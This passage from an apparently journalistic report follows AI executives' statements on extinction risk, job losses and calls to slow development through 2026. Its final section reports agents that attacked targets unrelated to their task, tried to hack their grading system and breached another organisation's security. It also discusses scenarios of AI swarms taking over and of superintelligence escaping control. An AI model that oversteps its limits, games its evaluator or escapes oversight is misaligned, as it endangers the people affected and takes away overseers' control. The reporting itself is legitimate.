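| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | Yes | No |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | No | No |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | No | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | No |

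Senior people at Google and Microsoft signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, though their chief executives did not. The signatories included James Manyika of Google and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran a start-up called Inflection AI and now leads AI at Microsoft, also signed.

The organisers kept the text short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. It includes no remedy and no request to anyone in particular, so Altman could sign it and train GPT-5 without contradicting himself. It also gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one percent could sign as readily as someone who put it at fifty, because either figure would justify making the risk a priority. But a company head who signed could not later claim that nobody had seen the danger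 coming.

That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. In the weeks before the summit, Hassabis compared AI's risks to climate change and said the world must not respond to them as slowly.

### Meta, Andreessen and the quieter chief executives

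The Decoder gave Meta's absence from the extinction statement a separate heading. The company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed. The Future of Life Institute, which records what AI leaders say about extreme risks, describes LeCun and Zuckerberg as the strongest opponents of such fears at any major AI company.

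LeCun argued that language models could not plan, remember or understand the physical world well enough to be dangerous. In October 2024 he called worries about human extinction "complete B.S." and said that people should have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence. He also disputed that intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. He argued that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers don't have to build that drive into a machine.

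His estimate of how far AI had to go now looks too high, since by mid-2026 models were writing most of the code at the largest AI companies. His point about dominance does not depend on timing, but it leaves out the danger Altman described in 2015, that a machine could harm people while pursuing an unrelated goal.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the alarm to a "moral panic". Zuckerberg was less dismissive. He said on a podcast in 2024 that it made sense to worry about biological weapons, but that Meta focused on risks it could already see and considered deception by AI systems a more theoretical, longer-term problem. He worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having a very strong AI to itself. That fear, which OpenAI's founders had shared, was a reason for Meta to keep publishing its models for anyone to download. The old objection about accidents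 also applied to Meta, which could not take back a model once people had downloaded it.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sat on Meta's board, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. In it, he listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that a death AI could have prevented was a form of murder.

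He was right that delay can do harm. If, to invent some figures, advanced AI would save two million lives a year, a six-month pause would mean a million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Anyone who thinks the danger is real, and that six months of safety research would help, will easily believe that a pause could lower the risk by that much. Andreessen didn't think the danger was real, and in an essay that June he had written that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

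Most heads of large technology companies were less alarmed. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because governments there had shown too little urgency about risk. Hassabis, who works for Pichai, continued to talk about the dangers. He told TIME that AI, like nuclear energy, was useful but potentially "terribly destructive". The Future of Life Institute concluded that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks but Google's did not. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

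### Altman softens his warnings

In January 2023 Altman said that the worst outcome from AI was "lights out for all of us". The next month he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, and in May the company proposed an international agency for superintelligence that would focus on reducing those risks. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute thought Altman had tempered his warnings.

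The institute campaigns for a slowdown, so it may notice this sort of retreat more readily than others would. It also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world" but omits the second half, in which he said there would be great companies in the meantime. The full remark sounds more like a dark joke than a forecast. The change in Altman's position is still plain without that quote, and it is clearest in what he asked of government. In 2023 he suggested to senators that the government require licences for AI models. In May 2025, when the models were much stronger, he told senators that requiring official approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

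The following month Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". The singularity is an old term for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Altman expected living through it to "feel impressive but manageable". He argued that an exponential curve looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, and that people in 2025 had already grown used to AI that would have astonished them in 2020. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

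He did acknowledge possible dangers. His plan was first to solve the alignment problem, which he defined as reliably getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gave social media feeds as an example of failed alignment, since they are very good at keeping people scrolling against their own better judgement.

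The argument about curves explains why people may not panic, but an AI with harmful aims could arrive just as gradually as a helpful one. Altman also relied on society being resilient and learning from its mistakes, but society could not learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. He did not indicate what OpenAI would do if it could not solve the alignment problem. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thanked him for setting out his views but accused him of trying to persuade readers that all would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

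OpenAI's position changed less than its chief executive's tone. In November 2025 the company said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy them without being able to control them. It also said research might help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself.

### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

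In July 2025, nine months after LeCun's remark about house cats, Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that superintelligence was "now in sight". Meta had just set up a new laboratory to build it and was offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

His letter was about who would use superintelligence. Zuckerberg said that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on handouts from what it produced. Meta would give everybody a personal superintelligence to help them reach their own goals, be better friends and become who they wanted to be. He expected people to reach it largely through smart glasses that could see and hear what they did. (Meta sells smart glasses.)

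As in his 2012 letter, Zuckerberg said Meta would do good by putting its product into as many hands as possible. But he added that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, a notable qualification from the main advocate of open release. He did not say what the concerns were. Nor did he discuss the possibility that a superintelligence could escape its owner's control, a problem that would multiply if each person had one.

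LeCun left Meta at the end of the year to start his own company.

### Amodei's hopes and fears

Amodei told senators in July 2023 that AI might enable people to create biological weapons within two or three years. His October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", surprised readers because it was almost entirely about AI's benefits. In it, he imagined AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade, with cures for most diseases and rapid growth in poor countries.

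He also explained why he normally talked about risks. He thought markets would deliver most of the benefits whatever he said, but the risks depended on what people chose to do, so a warning was more likely to change something. He also thought executives sounded like propagandists when they praised their own technology. He made an exception because he thought people needed what he later called "something inspiring to fight for".

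In January 2026 Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, returned to the dangers at a length of about 20,000 words. He asked readers to suppose that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in about 2027. He saw five reasons to be afraid of it:

1. The country might have hostile aims of its own.
2. It might obey anybody, including terrorists.
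3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. Even if it traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth.
5. It might change the world so fast that societies became unstable in ways nobody had foreseen.

Of the ways terrorists might use AI, he most feared biological attacks, because they could kill millions and are hard to defend against. He thought an attack was unlikely to happen as soon as it became feasible, but that the risk was serious over several years and across millions of potential attackers.

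Amodei ranked the groups most likely to misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then other autocracies, and then AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out his admission that it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". He reasoned that these companies run the data centres, understand the models best and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. Amodei was telling the public to watch companies like his closely, whereas Google's founders had asked the public in 2004 to trust them with more control than shareholders usually allow.

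### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Amodei also criticised people who were more worried than he was. He rejected "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He argued that this caused a backlash, and that by 2026 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities even though the danger was much closer.

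Amodei did not name the voices, and he had signed the extinction statement himself during the period he was describing. In a long reply titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi called this account of the backlash false and blamed a coordinated campaign by people with money and power at stake. He also complained that Amodei wrote of "autonomy risks" when he meant AI taking over and perhaps killing everyone, a meaning that readers who would rather not think about it can easily miss.

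The two sides also disagreed about why an AI might seek power. Pessimists argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable AI will tend to seek it. Amodei replied that people mistook this vague argument for proof, and that it assumed an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal, while real models are psychologically more complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, answered that an AI with a hundred goals would have as much use for power as one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

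Yudkowsky's logic seems right, but it does not show how strongly a trained model will pursue any of its goals. Amodei accepted a more modest version of the worry. He thought that some models would behave destructively, and that intelligence, persistence and poor control together were enough to endanger humanity's existence. Both men think the threat is real, but they differ over how likely it is and how much proof a government needs before taking expensive action.

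Harlan Stewart, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that Anthropic had quietly changed its position on the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In his essay, Amodei said that much stronger action would have to wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The comparison is a little unfair, since the older passage was about Anthropic's own conduct and the newer one was mainly about laws that bind everyone. But Stewart had identified a real shift, because a month after the essay Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own.

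### From disclosure to the power to block a release

The remedies Amodei proposed in January were modest beside his warnings. He wanted better methods for training models and inspecting their inner workings, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and an end to sales of advanced chips to China. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's economic proposals more newsworthy than the risks, most of which Amodei had described before. The economic proposals included higher taxes on the gains from AI and large-scale giving by the rich. Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

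Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He saw room only for "a slight moderation". He argued that if China could not buy chips, democracies would gain a lead of a few years and could use some of it to be careful. This depends on companies in democracies using the lead that way instead of racing each other, and he offered no way to make them do so.

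By June, Amodei wanted more than transparency. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks could, he said, endanger banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, because early rules can easily target the wrong things. Anthropic had learned this from its own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the effort.

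Amodei now proposed regulating the most powerful models like aircraft. Independent experts would have to test whether each one could carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or speed up AI research in ways that made those dangers worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, which he had reason to worry about because the Pentagon had blacklisted his company three months earlier.

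This was consistent with what Amodei had said in January, when he argued that stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence. It was also close to the licensing Altman had suggested in 2023 and argued against in 2025. But Altman's licences would have covered developing a model, while the power Amodei supported was to block its release. A ban on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

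Amodei worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and said that AI companies needed more separation of powers than ordinary businesses. He gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. He also warned that the airline model might soon be inadequate if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

### Arguing about the message itself

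By this time AI executives held nearly every position between them. In October 2025 Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public wanted it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it. Musk told senators in 2023 that there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and a year later he put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 percent. He was still building AI, and in late 2025 he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans".

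Leaders also disagreed about whether they should be frightening people. Amodei noted in June that it had become popular in the industry to say AI needed "better marketing". He rejected the idea completely, arguing that people were worried because they correctly saw real risks.

That August, Altman took the other side and criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and lost jobs, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). He thought it should talk about personal freedom and how AI could help people start small businesses. Zuckerberg had written something similar the year before. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reported that he regretted making the technology seem "scary".

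In a July interview published days after the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that the world was now "in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "awesome for the world". An industry analyst quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) disagreed that the singularity had arrived, because the models had been pursuing a task that people set them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Later that week, Altman said that AI probably would not kill everyone, but he would not rule it out or give a figure (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026).

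The cheerfulness had faded by mid-September, when *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quoted Altman on two ways that AI progress "could go very badly". In January Amodei had thought a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he asked the industry to slow down.

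## Company leaders on job loss, 2015 to 2026

Executives who warned that AI could cause human extinction seldom said when, but several of them gave percentages and dates for job losses. Some of those dates have passed. Warnings about job loss softened in the spring of 2026, while warnings about cyberattacks grew more urgent. Leaders of several large companies began telling workers that their jobs were safer than people feared.

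### Forecasts from 2015 to early 2026

In 2015, while running Y Combinator, Sam Altman said, "My job is to help people destroy jobs." In 2023 he told The Atlantic that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", and accused many people working on AI of pretending otherwise. Both remarks appear in a June 2026 Gizmodo article, *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. Altman did not say how many jobs would go, which ones or by when, and because some jobs disappear every year, his prediction was almost impossible to disprove.

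At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection AI, called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". He was describing their effect over many decades if governments left them entirely to the market. Two years later, he forecast a much faster change.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. He expected this to eventually reduce the need for people to write code.

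Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in an interview that Axios published on May 28, 2025. He said, without giving a probability, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, including jobs in law, finance and technology, and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. About 170 million Americans were working or looking for work at the time, and unemployment was a little over 4 percent, so such a rise would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed people.

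Amodei said companies like his had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and he wanted governments and other AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" it. He had spent that day on stage promoting his newest model's skill at writing code. He admitted it was strange to do both, but thought the warning would leave workers a little better off. He also suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models, and pointed out that this was not in his own financial interest.

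Altman was less pessimistic. In June 2025 he said that AI could already do the tasks of an entry-level employee, as Fortune (2025) reported. On his brother's podcast that month he predicted that "a lot of jobs will go away", but said people had always found new things to do and he did not believe they would ever run out of them. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said in 2025 that the industry should "be straight up" about which groups AI might displace.

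In February 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would match people at most professional tasks, if not all. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said AI would fully automate most of their tasks within 12 to 18 months. Amodei had forecast job losses among entry-level office workers. Suleyman's forecast covered office workers at every level, but it was about the automation of tasks rather than the loss of jobs. Reporters did not dwell on this difference, and Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck".

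### The softer message of 2026

On May 26, 2026, in a conversation with the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about jobs, having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office work by then. He also described letting AI answer his email and work messages, then going back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people. His experience is poor evidence about junior office jobs, because employers can automate those whether or not the people doing them would miss the work. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, quotes him defending his earlier warnings because the risk had seemed real, and adding that "it still may" be.

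In June, an interviewer on The Verge's podcast Decoder read Suleyman his February forecast and asked whether he stood by the timeline. "I said tasks," he replied. "So that does not mean jobs." He said that a job is a bundle of tasks, such as sending emails and preparing slides, and that automating some of them leaves people more time for judgement and creative work (transcript, *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*).

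Suleyman is right that he said "tasks" in February. But somebody who says that AI will fully automate most of a lawyer's tasks within 18 months, without adding that lawyers will keep their jobs, can expect listeners to conclude that many will lose them. When the interviewer pressed him on the wording, he said that AI would automate more and more "tasks, jobs, roles", whether that took a few years or 20.

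Jensen Huang of Nvidia drew the same distinction with a medical example. He said that ten years earlier "doomers" had told people not to become radiologists because computers would read the scans, but now there was a shortage of radiologists. He argued that reading a scan is a task, while the job is caring for patients. He worried that similar talk would scare people away from software engineering. Gizmodo counts this as a change of message because Huang had earlier said it was his industry's job to make sure that "nobody has to program". That seems exaggerated, since he had added that everybody would then be a programmer, which is more a boast about easier tools than a forecast of unemployment.

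Lehane had wanted to be straight with displaced workers, but in 2026 he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He now thought the industry should explain much better why AI would be good for people and their families. After graduating students booed mentions of AI at their ceremonies, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote a blog post telling them that they were better equipped for change than their elders. He conceded that people would insist on a say in how AI is used. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said workers should "be so happy" about AI because it would make their lives easier.

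Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI and jobs* also presents the argument that tasks are getting easier to automate but jobs are not. In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on AI's promise, in which he said he was surprised that so much of the talk from people developing AI was "filled with doom". Wilkins (2026) took this as a jab at Amodei in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI All the Time*.

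Anthropic mostly did not join in playing down job losses. In the same week as Altman's reversal, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In July, more than 200 economists and technology leaders signed a letter from Stanford's digital economy lab that named large-scale job displacement among the risks of the next ten years. Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, lists among the signatories Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the chief economists of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, who had dismissed fears of extinction. OpenAI's chief economist signed less than two months after Altman had played down the danger to jobs.

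### Whether Amodei changed his forecast

Rogelberg wrote that Altman and Amodei were both admitting they had been wrong. Altman did admit this, but the evidence about Amodei is a remark he made on May 5, 2026, beside Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Fortune (2026) linked this to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century English economist, noticed that people burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because efficiency made coal power cheaper. On this view, cheaper office work could lead customers to want much more of it.

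The remark describes one possible outcome and doesn't rule out a bad one. Rogelberg also made the reversal look larger by describing Amodei's forecast as being about half of all white-collar jobs, when it was only about entry-level ones.

In June he sounded gloomy again, writing in his policy essay that "significant enduring job loss" might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it broadly imitates human thinking (quoted in Business Today, 2026). He added that everyone should do all they could to minimise or prevent such losses. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* that Anthropic put an initial $200 million into research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

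In the economic policy framework it published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) was more cautious about numbers, writing that it was not seeking job displacement but that some might be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much". Its proposals depended on the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would open savings accounts for workers, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and top up the wages of people who had to take worse-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's forecast, the government would extend unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would support rules that slowed the pace at which firms replaced workers. It wanted these rules to bind every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause training.

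By late November, Amodei was still warning that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years and cause a serious employment crisis, according to *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026). If he meant five years from then, the end of his forecast period has moved from May 2030 to November 2031. He has maintained the warning throughout, though his emphasis has shifted back and forth, and his company has declined to quantify the job losses.

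### If AI does 60 percent of a job

Executives who distinguish tasks from jobs are right to do so, but whether jobs survive depends on how much more of the product customers buy once it becomes cheaper to make.

Take an invented firm where 100 people prepare tax returns, and suppose AI takes over work that used to fill 60 percent of their time. Each return now needs only 40 percent as much human work. If *a* is the share of the work that AI does, then

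workers needed = old number of workers × (1 − *a*) × (new output ÷ old output)

| Returns the firm sells | Workers it needs |
|---|---|
| The same number | 40 |
| Half as many again | 60 |
| Two and a half times as many | 100 |
| Three times as many | 120 |

AI does the same share of the job in every row, but employment can fall, hold steady or rise. To keep all 100 people, the firm has to sell two and a half times as many returns. In Amodei's example, AI does 90 percent of the work, and he predicted that the remaining 10 percent would expand to fill everyone's day. That happens only if customers want ten times the output. If AI does the whole job, the firm needs no people to do it, however much demand grows.

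Customers will buy more mainly because the price falls, and it may not fall very far. If wages were the firm's only cost and AI were free, it could cut its price by 60 percent. Selling two and a half times as many tax returns would then bring in the same revenue, which is plausible for a popular product. But if wages are only half of its costs, the price can fall by just 30 percent. To keep everyone in work, customers would then have to spend 75 percent more on tax returns in total, although most people need only one a year.

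The arithmetic can also overstate the problem. Somebody has to check the AI's work, and if checking takes 10 of the 60 hours it saves, the firm only needs to double its sales. People may also find new tasks to do for their clients. Software engineering is the most encouraging case so far. AI already writes much of the code, yet in May 2026 the job site Indeed had over 18 percent more openings for software engineers than a year earlier, while openings of all kinds were down 4.3 percent.

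The calculation assumes that everyone in the firm does the same mix of tasks, which isn't true of real offices. If 60 juniors sort documents and 40 seniors advise clients, an AI that sorts documents does 60 percent of the firm's work and all of the juniors' work. The seniors' pay may even rise. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which automating the less expert parts of an occupation raises pay for the job that remains, while automating the expert parts lowers it. Suleyman's distinction is therefore less reassuring for people without established careers, the group Amodei's forecast was about.

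### Employment and layoffs by late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei made his forecast. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The table lists only the forecasts that included a time frame, so it omits Altman's remarks of 2015 and 2023 and Suleyman's of 2024.

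| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI can code like a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Passed; by mid-2026 AI wrote most of the code at the largest AI companies |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone and unemployment at 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | The early date has passed without either; the outer limit is open |
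| Suleyman, February 2026: AI fully automates most office tasks | February to August 2027 | Open |

Researchers at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, produced some of the best evidence against the early end of his range. In March 2026 they said their method would clearly detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment doubled from 3 to 6 percent in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) noted that this had not happened yet.

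In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among everyone else. He noted that no occupation in the government's database consisted entirely of tasks Claude could do, and that people still had to direct it and catch its mistakes. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, or at least not because of AI. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) concluded that the data undermined the size and timing of Amodei's forecast. Outside researchers at the Yale Budget Lab also found no significant change since ChatGPT's release in the mix of occupations or in how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed.

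But unemployment by occupation is a poor way to identify the people Amodei was worried about. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation. McCrory acknowledged that employers had hired fewer young people for the most exposed roles over the previous year. Large technology companies hire nearly 50 percent fewer new graduates than before the pandemic, according to figures in the Miami Herald, though many began cutting back before AI could do much of the work.

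Companies have attributed relatively few layoffs to AI so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend, though those jobs are little help to laid-off office workers such as graphic designers.

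The figure of 208,000 could be too high or too low. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff, and that layoffs help to pay for AI. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in the spring of 2026 after planning to spend at least $125 billion that year on AI, so some of them may have lost their jobs because Meta needed to fund AI rather than because AI could do their work. The figure could be too low because companies don't announce a layoff when they leave a post empty. Axios predicted in 2025 that companies would first stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and only then replace their remaining staff with AI. If that is right, weaker hiring of young people will be among the first signs to appear, and layoffs will be among the last.

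Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, worked out three possible paths to 2030. They attached no probabilities to any of them:

- With modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point.
- With substantial change, the economy is about 8 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and employment in office and professional work falls by around 4 percent.
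- With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work, and nearly one in five of the people in such work is unemployed.

Even on the extreme path, overall unemployment reaches only about 12 percent in 2030, near the bottom of Amodei's range. His upper figure of 20 percent is well above anything his own institute modelled. The model leaves out robots, financial crises and the further job losses that follow when unemployed people spend less, all of which could raise unemployment further.

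The three paths diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the calm figures of 2026 are consistent with all three. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that the economists expect the next year or two to show which path the country is on. Unemployment can also rise quickly. It went from 5 to 10 percent in about two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007, and the latest date in Amodei's forecast is more than three years away.

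### Explanations for the softening

Altman attributed his change of mind to new evidence, reasonably, since the job losses he had expected by 2026 had not appeared. But researchers had also seen little effect on employment in 2025, when executives were making their starkest forecasts. If only the figures had changed his mind, he would also have to explain why one year of little effect should settle a question about the next five, and he didn't say that it had.

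Gizmodo's explanation was that AI had become unpopular because people feared for their jobs, and that this had begun to cost companies money. Local campaigns were blocking data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies need in order to grow. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told Axios that the industry needed "social permission". Lehane came close to confirming Gizmodo's explanation when he complained that alarming talk had consequences. Suleyman denied it when the Decoder interviewer asked whether political pressure had changed how he talked. He said that his beliefs had not changed in six months and that he had published a book of warnings three years earlier. He could have kept the same beliefs and still chosen to emphasise different ones.

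Rogelberg suggested another financial motive. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations of about $1 trillion each. This is the weakest of the explanations. Investors might prefer a company that does not provoke politicians into taxing or restricting it, but they might also pay more for one whose product can replace expensive employees. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon had sold shares to the public decades earlier, so a coming sale cannot explain why Suleyman, Huang or Bezos sounded cheerful. It also does not explain why Amodei returned to warning of lasting job losses in June, while Anthropic was preparing its sale. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, in an offering that Fortune put at $81 billion, and within a week Puri reported his warning of an employment crisis.

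Public hostility explains more of the pattern than planned share sales do, because it affected every company that softened its message, whether or not the company was about to sell shares. It also affected Anthropic, which needs data centres too, but Amodei had rejected the call for better marketing.

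## The call to slow AI development, September to December 2026

By the summer of 2026 several executives sounded calmer about jobs, but their companies were having trouble keeping AI models under control. In July and August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and got past another organisation's security, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. In late July Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so society could catch up. By mid-September the leaders of four competing AI laboratories had publicly backed a slowdown.

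### A resignation and a petition

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He had considered Anthropic the more cautious company, but he now wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

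Researchers had left both companies over safety before. But Coxon had worked on making models more capable, so his complaint can't be explained by a safety team's disappointment at losing an internal argument. He claimed that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Huamani said more cautiously that some of them believe this, and Coxon didn't say how many do.

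The most striking support came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He meant a plan for controlling superintelligent AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*). Hubinger's reply is better evidence than Coxon's posts because he was still at the company and responsible for the problem he said it had not solved.

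More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* noted that Dario Amodei was one of them. These companies employ many thousands of people, so the petition doesn't show what most employees think. Its request was more specific than the 2023 pause letter. The signers were worried about companies using AI to build better AI, and they wanted the government's help because no company could slow its competitors down.

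### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon's posts. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly for this reason, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

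The other was the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei accepted that the damage was minimal, but he thought this was because the agents were not very capable. He thought a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic had reported similar, less severe incidents. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to them.

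The two reasons support each other, because if the agents' abilities grow faster while their behaviour stays the same, there is less time to correct that behaviour. Amodei estimated that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months, between March and September 2027. He said only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so the absence of a takeover in 2027 would not prove him wrong.

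He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company takes in embedded evaluators, who check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
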